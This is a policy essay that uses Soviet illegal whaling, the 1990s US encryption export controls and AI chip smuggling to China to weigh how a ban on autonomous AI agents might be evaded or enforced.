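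Until 1972 the IWC set its Antarctic limit in "blue whale units", based on how much oil each species yielded. One blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, 2.5 humpbacks or six sei whales. Whalers could fill the limit with any mix of permitted species, so one species could collapse while the total catch stayed within the limit. Ivashchenko and Clapham recount in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that the limit stayed near 15,000 units through the 1950s, although the IWC's scientific advisers recommended less. The Netherlands in particular argued that the evidence of decline was too uncertain to act on. After independent scientists assessed the stocks, the limit fell to 9,000 units in 1963–64 and 4,500 in 1965–66.

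In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The moratorium, which is still in force, does not cover subsistence hunting by indigenous communities or whales killed under scientific permits. It gave the IWC no power to punish violators, and whaling countries still decide the penalties.

### Two sets of books

The Soviet Union signed the whaling treaty and began breaking it in 1948. Over 40 years it reported killing 185,778 whales in the Antarctic but killed at least 338,336 (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011). *Soviet Illegal Whaling*, their 2011 paper, draws on interviews with former whalers and once-secret documents. It estimates that the Soviet Union killed about 180,000 whales illegally worldwide, and later archival work produced almost the same figure. In the North Pacific, the Soviet Union killed at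 least 190,183 whales and reported about 169,600 (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific*).

The totals hide large differences between species:

| Species | Ocean | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Sperm | Antarctic | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |
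| North Pacific right | North Pacific | 11 | 681 |
| Sperm | North Pacific | 132,505 | 153,686 |
| Sei | North Pacific | 11,363 | 7,698 |

The fleets reported more fin whales in the Antarctic, and more sei whales in the North Pacific, than they killed. They probably overreported these legal catches to account for oil and meat from protected whales, though Ivashchenko and Clapham say the reasons are not entirely clear. The historian Kurk Dorsey has suggested that the Soviet Union inflated its reports so that the season would close early and its competitors would go home, but a quick check of the catch data by Ivashchenko and Clapham did not support this.

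In the North Pacific, the fleets left 25,564 whales of some species out of their reports and made up 4,996 of others. The difference between the actual and reported totals is therefore only 20,568, which understates the deception.

The false reports also misled the people who wrote the rules. Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific and reported many of them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males. It therefore lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage them to hunt the smaller females, which were already badly depleted.

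### Working to the plan

Soviet whaling doesn't fit well with the theory of illegal markets, which assumes that people break a ban because they expect to profit. According to Pacific Standard (2013), the country had little real demand for whale products. Two historians of whaling calculated that Soviet whale oil cost 2.4 times as much to produce as to buy abroad, although they unknowingly used the false catch figures. Some internal reports described the large fleets as profitable in the 1960s, but the state set the prices, so it is hard to know what "profit" meant. A fleet could keep operating without a profit as long as it met its production targets.

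Crews earned a 25 per cent bonus for meeting a target and 60 per cent for exceeding it by a fifth. Planners often set the next year's target at what the fleet had just achieved. Suppose a fleet with a target of 1,000 whales killed 1,200 and earned the larger bonus. Its next target might be 1,200, and it would then have to kill 1,440 to earn the same bonus. The plan also measured output by weight, even if the carcasses were rotten. Crews often stripped off the blubber and threw the rest away.

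Soviet inspectors sailed with the whaling fleets, but their superiors also wanted the fleets to meet production targets. On one North Pacific fleet, the *Dalniy Vostok*, 73 per cent of the kills in 1966 broke the rules, and the fleet still missed its target. In 1968 its inspectors received two telegrams at once. In one, a senior official in the fisheries ministry condemned the hunting of undersized whales. The other was a suggestion that the fleet add 12,000 tonnes to its output. The inspectors gave the captains strict warnings, and the fleet then caught nothing for three days. The ministry eventually told inspectors and captains to work together to fulfil the plan.

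In Clapham and Ivashchenko's *A Whale of a Deception*, the biologist Yuri Mikhalev describes complaining about illegal whaling to the fisheries minister, Alexander Ishkov. Ishkov offered to stop it the next day if Mikhalev could say what would replace it in the Five-Year Plan. When Mikhalev warned that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, Ishkov answered that the grandchildren could not remove him from his job.

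Individual whalers did respond to money, but their pay depended on output rather than the price of whale oil, so a weak market or a good substitute would have done little to stop them. A ban on autonomous agents could fail in a similar way if a government ordered its ministries or armed forces to automate a fixed share of their work by a certain date.

### Suspicions that nobody pursued

Other whaling countries noticed that something was wrong. Their crews saw Soviet ships hunting outside the season. The Soviet Union also doubled its Antarctic fleets from two to four while promising to take only a fifth of the catch limit. In 1961–62 it reported killing 18.5 per cent of all the whales taken there, but its true share was 28 per cent.

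At IWC meetings in the 1950s, Soviet delegates supported lower catch limits. In 1960, whaling companies and officials meeting in Norway heard the accusation that the Russians voted for strict rules because only their competitors obeyed them. The Norwegians did not repeat this at the IWC because they feared the Soviet Union would leave the treaty. The IWC also had no procedure for one country to report another's violations.

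The best evidence came from numbered steel tags that scientists fired into whales to track their movements. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding one tag in a sperm whale and another in a fin whale, but scientists had fired both into humpbacks. Graeme Chittleborough, an Australian biologist, calculated that humpbacks south of Australia were dying much faster than the reported catches could explain. He published this in 1965, citing the two tags but not naming the Soviet Union. Nobody at the IWC followed it up. By then Soviet fleets had killed about 25,000 humpbacks in two seasons, and whaling stations on the coasts of Australia and New Zealand had closed because too few humpbacks were left to hunt.

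### The records that survived

Soviet planners and scientists needed accurate figures, so each expedition kept a second, secret log. On his first voyage, in 1964, Mikhalev saw a senior biologist record a Bryde's whale as a sei whale on a KGB officer's orders. Bryde's whales do not live in the Antarctic, so a correct entry would have revealed that the fleet was hunting on its way there.

Even the secret documents differed from one another. In 1967 the production report for the *Dalniy Vostok* listed 4,785 whales, and any protected right, blue or gray whales it included were recorded under other names. Reports by the fleet's scientists and inspectors listed 5,097, including 132 right whales, 124 gray whales and 43 blue whales. Where the sources conflicted, Ivashchenko and colleagues relied on the scientists' and inspectors' figures because people who had worked on the ships confirmed them.

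Several biologists kept copies of the records after they left the industry. One of them, Dmitriy Tormosov, saved more than 57,000 individual catch records. The secret came out by chance in the early 1990s, when a South African scientist complained that he had data on too few right whale fetuses for a study. An American colleague mentioned this to Alexey Yablokov, a Russian biologist advising President Boris Yeltsin, and Yablokov offered data on several hundred. Hunting right whales had been banned since 1935, so data on that many could only have come from illegal hunting on a large scale. Yablokov revealed the whole campaign at a conference in Texas in late 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

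A state that deceives other countries usually needs accurate records for its own use, and an insider can preserve them. But the whaling records became public about 45 years after the campaign began, and only because the government that had kept them secret no longer existed. They helped scientists understand the damage but came too late to prevent it.

### Whales of a convenient length

The Soviet records also exposed cheating by Japan. The IWC's minimum length for sperm whales was 11.6 metres, and few females grow that long. *Stretching the truth* (Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2016) compared the lengths Japan reported for the Southern Hemisphere with the true lengths from one Soviet fleet that hunted at similar latitudes.

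From 1960 to 1971, Japan reported killing 5,799 female whales and recorded 98 per cent of them as long enough to be legal. The Soviet fleet killed 5,536 females, and fewer than 3 per cent of them were long enough. Japan recorded 88.5 per cent of its females as between 11.6 and 12.0 metres long, an implausibly narrow range for a wild animal. It also recorded 10,433 of 10,479 males (99.6 per cent) as legal, compared with 75 per cent in the Soviet data. Males grow much larger than females, but many males in warmer waters are young and small. A gunner judging a swimming whale from a moving boat could hardly have avoided the small ones so consistently.

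International observers began sailing with the fleets in 1972, and the proportion of Japanese-caught females above the old minimum length then fell to 9 per cent. Clapham and Ivashchenko treat this as further evidence of earlier cheating. The IWC lowered the minimum length in the same year, which weakens that evidence, because even honest whalers would then have started to kill the small females they had been avoiding.

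A comparison from the North Pacific is stronger evidence of false reporting. *What's the catch?* (Ivashchenko and Clapham, 2015) compares Japanese and Soviet catches in an area where both countries hunted in August 1969. Japan reported killing 461 females, 454 of them of legal size. A Soviet fleet killed 250 females there that month, and only 8 were of legal size, although Soviet crews had every reason to look for the largest whales. Nobody has found secret logs from the Japanese factory ships, so this evidence is statistical. But retired staff and biologists kept true records from Japan's coastal whaling stations, and these show that the stations falsified their reports.

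Regulators could look for similar patterns in what AI developers report. If the law capped how long a system could work without human approval, a cluster of systems reported just under the cap might suggest false reporting. It would be much weaker evidence than the whale lengths were, because unlike whalers, who cannot choose how long a whale is, developers can lawfully design systems to stay just under the cap.

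### Observers from the other whaling country

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed them for 17 years. It refused to discuss the scheme while some countries were outside the treaty, then demanded a larger share of the catch as a condition, and at one point said it would accept observers only from communist countries.

When the observer scheme began, Japanese observers sailed on Soviet ships and Soviet observers on Japanese ones. The Soviet Union was selling whale meat to Japan, so a Japanese observer had a reason to ignore violations even without a bribe. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how catcher boats radioed ahead when they had killed a protected whale. The crew then had to keep the observer off the deck for about half an hour, which they could do by holding a fake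 birthday party with vodka. Soviet whalers killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year. Some observers also agreed to record three undersized whales as two larger ones.

In *Implications of SC/61/IA 20*, Brownell, Ivashchenko and colleagues blame the choice of inspectors, who came only from countries with a stake in the whaling they inspected. But independence alone would not have been enough. From 1976 to 1986, the United States sent two observers, both biologists who spoke fluent Japanese, to Japan's coastal stations. Their supervisor said whalers lied to them about when catches would arrive and sent them to stations hundreds of miles away. They were lucky to see half the whales landed in a season.

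Even so, large-scale illegal hunting by the Soviet Union stopped once observers were on board, and the whale lengths that Japan reported became believable. A crew can hide one blue whale from an observer much more easily than it can hide thousands. An inspector in a data centre might similarly notice a large business built on illegal agents but miss a single agent that runs for an hour.

### Permits, objections and withdrawal

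The treaty gave governments three lawful ways to keep whaling after 1986. Its drafters had included them partly to persuade whaling countries to join.

Article VIII lets any member issue permits to kill whales for scientific research. The government decides how many whales to take, and the IWC cannot refuse the permit. The whalers may sell the meat. The Soviet Union had often used such permits in the Antarctic, and according to Ivashchenko and Clapham none of that research led to a publication. Japan began issuing these permits for the Antarctic in 1987, as its commercial hunt there ended. Its first Antarctic programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. The second, which began in 2005, aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales.

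Australia challenged the second programme at the International Court of Justice. In March 2014 the court ruled, by 12 votes to 4, that the permits did not qualify under Article VIII. It accepted that the programme involved scientific research in a broad sense, but found that its design was not reasonable for achieving its stated aims. Japan had given little thought to non-lethal methods and had not properly justified the numbers it planned to kill. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales and produced two peer-reviewed papers based on its data. The court judged the programme by its design and did not rest its decision on the motives of Japanese officials, so its finding was narrower than Ivashchenko and Clapham's claim that the ruling confirmed Japan's wish to get around the moratorium.

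Japan cancelled one Antarctic hunt after the court struck down its existing permits, but it could still issue new ones. In late 2015 it returned with a new programme to kill 333 minke whales a year.

A member can also exempt itself from a new rule by objecting within 90 days. Norway objected to the moratorium and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. The Soviet Union objected too, and Russia has never withdrawn the objection, so it could lawfully resume commercial whaling. Iceland did not object in time, but it left the IWC in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation against the moratorium, and resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

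The third way out is to leave. Norway and the Netherlands did so in 1959 during a quarrel over how to divide the Antarctic catch, and while they were outside, each whaling country set its own limit. The total catch in 1959–60 was 15,512 units, compared with an earlier limit of 14,500. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. It also stopped hunting in the Antarctic, and its total catch has since been lower than under its research permits.

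A country that left the Montreal Protocol would have lost its trade in CFCs with members. The whaling treaty had no comparable penalty, and most of the outside pressure came from the United States, which threatened to restrict access to its fishing grounds. That threat led Japan to withdraw its objection to the moratorium in the 1980s, shortly before it began issuing research permits.

Without exemptions and the right to opt out of rules, the main whaling countries might never have joined the treaty, and none of its rules would have bound them. The drafters of a treaty on autonomous agents would face the same choice between allowing such exceptions and risking that countries stay out. An exemption for research would be especially tempting because governments will want to study the systems they forbid. If each government could approve its own projects and let laboratories sell the results,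 the exemption could end up sustaining an industry, as Japan's did for whaling. An outside body with the power to refuse permits would prevent this, but some governments might then decline to sign.

### Why whaling declined

In the early 1960s whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year. In 2023 the three remaining commercial whaling countries killed about 825: 507 in Norway, 294 in Japan and 24 in Iceland. The moratorium can explain only part of this fall, because much of it came earlier. Whales had become scarce, and the IWC had cut the Antarctic limit by more than two-thirds by 1966. The Soviet Union closed or converted four of its last five whaling fleets between 1975 and 1979. It ended all whaling in 1987, although it had objected to the moratorium and so was not bound by it. Ivashchenko and Clapham attribute the decision to end whaling to the moratorium together with the high cost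 of running the last fleet.

Demand fell as well. Japanese people ate more than 200,000 tonnes of whale meat in 1962 and now eat around 2,000 tonnes a year. About nine-tenths of the drop came before the moratorium, but consumption was limited by how many whales the fleets caught, so these figures reflect scarcity as well as changing tastes.

Recent catches are better evidence of weak demand. Norway and Japan now set their own quotas but do not fill them. In 2023 Norwegian whalers caught about half of their quota, and Japanese whalers less than 80 per cent. Iceland's only company hunting fin whales kept its ships in port in 2025 and blamed poor prices in Japan. The market appears to limit these whalers' catch more than the law does.

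Subsidies have probably slowed the decline in Japan's catch. The government budgeted about ¥5 billion ($45 million) for whaling in 2019. In 2024 a Japanese company launched a new factory ship, and whalers began killing fin whales again.

The moratorium may have weakened demand too, since a generation of Japanese children grew up rarely eating whale. It has also kept commercial fleets from returning to the Antarctic as some whale populations recover. It probably did more to prevent a revival of whaling than to cause the original decline. Market forces would help a ban on autonomous agents less, because demand would probably be growing when the ban took effect, and agents, unlike whales, do not become scarce with use.

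## Can a government restrict something that can be copied?

Smugglers have to obtain every tonne of CFCs they sell, but anyone who has one copy of a program can make another at almost no cost. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, software that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government abandoned most of the restrictions in 2000, after a decade of disputes known as the crypto wars.

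### Encryption as a weapon

American intelligence agencies feared that good, cheap encryption would stop them from reading foreign communications, and the police feared it would stop them from tapping telephones. No law prevented Americans from using strong encryption at home, but the government classed it as a munition and required a licence to export it. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), a researcher's recollection of the dispute, explains that the export rule gave officials influence over domestic products too. Companies wanted to sell the same product worldwide, and they knew the government would not license one it could not break.

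The strength of encryption depends largely on the length of the key. Each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. In the early 1990s the US government usually let companies export keys of up to 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations and a few larger machines. The American edition of Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys, which have about 300 trillion trillion times as many possible values.

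In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him.

Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, as a book. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and turn the text back into a working program. European volunteers later did this with a newer version of PGP. The export rules of late 1996 exempted printed code but covered the same code on a floppy disk, according to the U.S. appeals court ruling in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). Officials reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan.

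### A chip with a key for the police

In April 1993 the government offered companies a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, and companies could export it freely, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key. At the start of a call, the chip would send the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could identify the chip from the intercepted call, obtain both halves of its key and decrypt the conversation.

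In 1992, AT&T had announced a telephone encryption device without such access. Government officials had persuaded the company to recall it and sell a Clipper version instead, and promised to buy a large number. The devices cost more than $1,000 each, and no other company ever produced a complete product based on the system.

In 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T's own laboratories, found that users could keep the chip's strong encryption while disabling the government's access. NIST, the government's standards institute, replied in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that its researchers had known of this possibility and accepted it, and that the flaw did not expose users' messages to anyone else. It added that people who wanted to evade wiretaps would probably choose something simpler, such as a device without the chip. But this point undermined the case for Clipper as much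 as Blaze's discovery did, because the scheme was voluntary and criminals who knew about it could avoid it.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without the flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have attracted thieves. Clipper also required special hardware, while ordinary computers could encrypt messages with software that cost almost nothing per copy.

### Bernstein's four pages of code

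Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short code that is very hard to reverse. He wrote Snuffle, a program that used any suitable hash function to encrypt messages. Its source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it, and at first also demanded one for his academic paper.

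He sued, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The licensing system let officials refuse permission on vague grounds, set no firm deadline once they referred a case to the President, and allowed no appeal to a court, so the majority held that it violated the constitutional protection of free speech. The dissenting judge answered that most people want encryption code for what it does and have no interest in reading it.

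The majority called its ruling narrow, saying that much software surely expresses nothing, and took no position on object code, the version that a computer runs. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, then sent the case back to a lower court in April 2000 because the government had loosened the rules. That same month another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in a law professor's case that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but said that judges should also consider what the code can do.

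### Why the government retreated

The US government loosened its export rules for encryption in two steps. In late 1996 President Clinton took civilian encryption off the State Department's munitions list and put it under the Commerce Department. Companies could then export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of mass-market products with keys of any length to most countries after a single review. It also let programmers post open-source encryption online if they notified officials. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a slide deck by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger, lists these two changes as the main turning points.

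The government could not stop determined individuals from distributing PGP, because anyone could copy it for free. Unlike a seized shipment of cocaine, a deleted copy could be replaced at no cost, and most distributors gave the program away, so enforcement had no profits to reduce. The government could still frighten people with prosecution, but only those within its reach. But copying does not fully explain the government's retreat, because PGP was already abroad in 1991 and the controls lasted nearly nine more years. During that time they continued to restrain companies, which officials could easily find and punish.

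Those restraints were expensive for American firms because buyers could get encryption from foreign suppliers instead. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Programmers in Australia wrote a free encryption library that became the basis of OpenSSL, which much of the web later used. A global ban would reduce the problem of foreign supply if every country with capable suppliers joined and enforced it.

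Online shopping gave ordinary businesses a reason to oppose the controls. Shoppers who typed in credit-card numbers needed protection from thieves, and American companies wanted customers overseas. If keys were weak enough for intelligence agencies to break, criminals would eventually be able to break them too. Software companies and banks could also lobby Congress openly, unlike users of a banned drug, who have little political influence.

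The courts' role is harder to assess. The White House announced the final loosening in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory, which suggests the case mattered. But industry was lobbying hard at the same time, and the Sixth Circuit's decision came after the new rules. Officials probably saw a growing risk of defeat in court, but no final ruling forced them to act.

### What the controls delayed

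Another view of the crypto wars is that the government got much of what it wanted for most of a decade. Agencies that intercept large numbers of messages care less about the few people who install PGP than about whether ordinary phones and browsers encrypt by default. Blaze says the threat of losing export sales discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products just as engineers were developing the early web. AT&T's recall of its first device is a clear example.

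The delay after 2000 is harder to attribute to the controls. WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages by default only in 2016, and browsers began to load most web pages over encrypted connections around the same time. By then companies had been free to export strong encryption for 16 years. Cost, awkward software and lack of interest also slowed adoption, and PGP remained difficult for most people to use.

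The police also lost less than they had feared when the controls ended. Blaze reports that American investigators met encryption in only 6 of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that encryption never stopped them from getting the evidence. He argues that investigators had learned to obtain messages or keys from the computers at either end of a conversation.

The controls did lasting damage to security. To sell abroad, companies had built deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption into the standards that protect web connections. They left it there after the rules changed so that new software would still work with old software. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that engineers assumed the weak encryption was harmless because modern browsers did not request it and the engineers believed almost no servers still offered it.

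In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that exploited browser bugs to force a connection to use the old, weak keys. Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) found that 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted these keys. Logjam, announced two months later, exploited a flaw in the standard itself. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015, reprinted 2019) found that 8.4 per cent of secure sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Most of these sites shared one of two 512-bit numbers. After a week of computing for each number, the researchers could break individual connections in about a minute.

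The designers of those keys intended that only the US National Security Agency could break them. After twenty years of advances in mathematics and computing, a university team could break them too. Adrian, one of the researchers behind Logjam, concludes in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the export rules harmed even people who used modern encryption.

### Britain, Apple and the European Union

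Governments have since put more pressure on the companies that run communication services. In January 2025, according to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups that belonged to customers around the world and that Apple itself could not read. In February Apple stopped offering this encryption in Britain rather than build a way around it. The US Director of National Intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

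The order removed a convenient default from millions of people, but anyone in Britain could still encrypt files with free software before uploading them. Removing the default may be enough if the purpose is to read ordinary suspects' backups, but it would do little against a careful criminal.

The European Union has debated a similar measure since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that could require messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse. To search encrypted messages, a service would have to scan them on the user's phone before encrypting them. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to exclude messages with end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. In November 2025 national governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, but they still had to negotiate the final law with the Parliament. Like the order to Apple,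 compulsory scanning would work only on people who kept using services that obeyed the law.

### Copying an AI model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and a fast internet connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over two hours. Many developers publish "open-weight" models that anyone may download. A government can order websites to remove such a model, but it can't recall the copies that people already have.

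The software that turns a model into an agent is even easier to copy. A simple version prompts the model for its next action, carries it out, feeds the result back to the model and repeats. A law that banned agents but permitted capable models would resemble the rules that Bernstein mocked, which controlled encryption but left its main component unrestricted. A programmer could write the missing software in a few pages of code.

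The delay before open models match the best closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers, therefore matters a great deal. Edwards and Emberson compared the two for the research group Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), using an index that combines many tests of ability. They found that since January the best open models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the gap at three months.

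*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests a longer delay. It measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had already reached on 17 sets of tests. The gap was 4 to 6 months when the test questions were public but 8 to 10 months when they were private, and had grown since January 2025. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. But some testers ran open models through outside companies whose technical faults may have lowered those models' scores.

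If closed models first became capable of running dangerous agents in January, these estimates imply that a comparable model would become available for anyone to download sometime between May and November. A later ban could still prevent the release of better models, but it would have to deal with every copy already in circulation. To avoid that, governments would need to restrict the release of weights beforehand, including in China, where companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai publish some of the strongest open models.

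American courts might treat such restrictions differently from the encryption rules. People do not read a trillion weights to learn an idea, so weights look more like object code, on which the Ninth Circuit took no position. An agent's source code has a stronger claim to protection as speech. A law against running agents would be easier to defend than one against publishing code, because it would regulate what people do with the software.

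### Running one

In 1991, anyone with a copy of the encryption program PGP could run it on an ordinary home computer, but a copy of a large AI model is useless without powerful chips. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a one-terabyte model takes 13 of them, which would cost $325,000 at about $25,000 each. Those chips could run several agents at once, but a business with thousands of busy agents would need many more. Governments can try to control the chips, although smugglers already move them across borders. A treaty could also require monitoring of the hardware.

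Smaller models weaken a limit on hardware. A model with 27 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. One programmer, commenting on *How far behind are open models*, uses a model of that size for routine coding but says it needs close supervision, which makes it a poor autonomous agent for now. But developers keep making smaller models more capable. A hardware limit that stops dangerous agents today could fail within a few years, much as the 512-bit keys did, unless governments keep tightening it.

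## How do banned AI chips reach China?

Governments have a better chance of controlling chips than programs, because chips cannot be copied over the internet. Each one has to be made in a factory and shipped to a data centre, which may need thousands. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands of them into the country. Chinese companies have also rented such chips in data centres abroad, which American officials generally allowed until November 2026.

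### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department began requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, then sold China versions that fell just below the performance limits. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that officials tightened the rules a year later to cover those versions and restricted sales to overseas companies headquartered in China.

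Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the new limits, and China imported almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the department began requiring licences for the H20. It lifted this restriction in July, but by then China's government was becoming wary of American chips, and it soon restricted H20 imports itself.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip but not Nvidia's best. The Commerce Department now reviews H200 applications case by case. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker ships to American customers. By May the department had approved nearly 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. It is unclear how many arrived.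 HeadTopics' *US-Exportgenehmigungen* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a congressional committee in July that very few had been delivered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its parent company has its headquarters in the United States. The bureau chose these countries because it sees a high risk of diversion there, meaning that someone sends lawfully bought, controlled goods to a forbidden buyer or use. The rule also restricts large-scale rental of chips to Chinese companies.

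### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an older A100 as about a third.

The central estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China has roughly 9 per cent of the world's capacity. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's capacity.

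Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same quantity in two ways. One starts outside China, with diverted chips. Researchers added up the allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of this total, and no court has established the full amount in either.

The researchers first reduced the total to account for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. In their model, the share diverted could be as low as half for the Supermicro servers and zero for Megaspeed's missing chips. They then increased the result to account for undiscovered smuggling. This method gives a median estimate of about 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

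The increase depends on the share of diverted chips that investigators and journalists have detected. The model's median estimate of that share is about 25 per cent, so a total of 530,000 diverted chips implies about 130,000 detected. With the same number detected, the total would be 1.3 million if the true rate were 10 per cent, and about 160,000 if it were 80 per cent.

Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate in its main text, but 10 to 60 per cent in a footnote. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate, since a rate of 60 per cent would imply about 220,000 chips, compared with 160,000 at 80 per cent.

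Epoch AI's detection rate is an educated guess, drawing on estimates that authorities detect about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It expects authorities to detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of drug smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can use invoices and bank records to uncover earlier shipments.

The other method estimates how many chips dealers inside China resell. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, while users arrange the rest themselves. For example, if 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips, they would sell 120,000 in total, which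 implies about 146,000 smuggled chips. Over both years, this method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averaged simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion method because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging narrowed the interval, which makes sense if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But both methods rely partly on the same news investigations and some of the same cases, so the published interval is probably too narrow.

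Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used their figure to project smuggling through 2025.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | – | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 | 280,000 |
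| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 | – | 159,000 |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100-equivalents, both years | – | 452,000 | 663,000 |

The gap is larger in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more of the newest chips. The three agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for its resale estimate.

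### Charges, pleas and convictions

The largest criminal case concerns servers made by Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a California company. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a sales manager named Ruei-Tsang Chang and a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China.

The $2.5 billion often cited in news reports of this smuggling case is the value of the servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the company passed many of them on to China, but the only amount they specify is at least $510 million in a few weeks of April and May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They also accuse Sun of helping to stage thousands of dummy servers for a Commerce Department inspection. The Chinese factory that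 kept a legal chemical "just for show" deceived its inspectors in much the same way.

The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and his trial is set for 2 November 2026. Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro, which denies knowing about the scheme.

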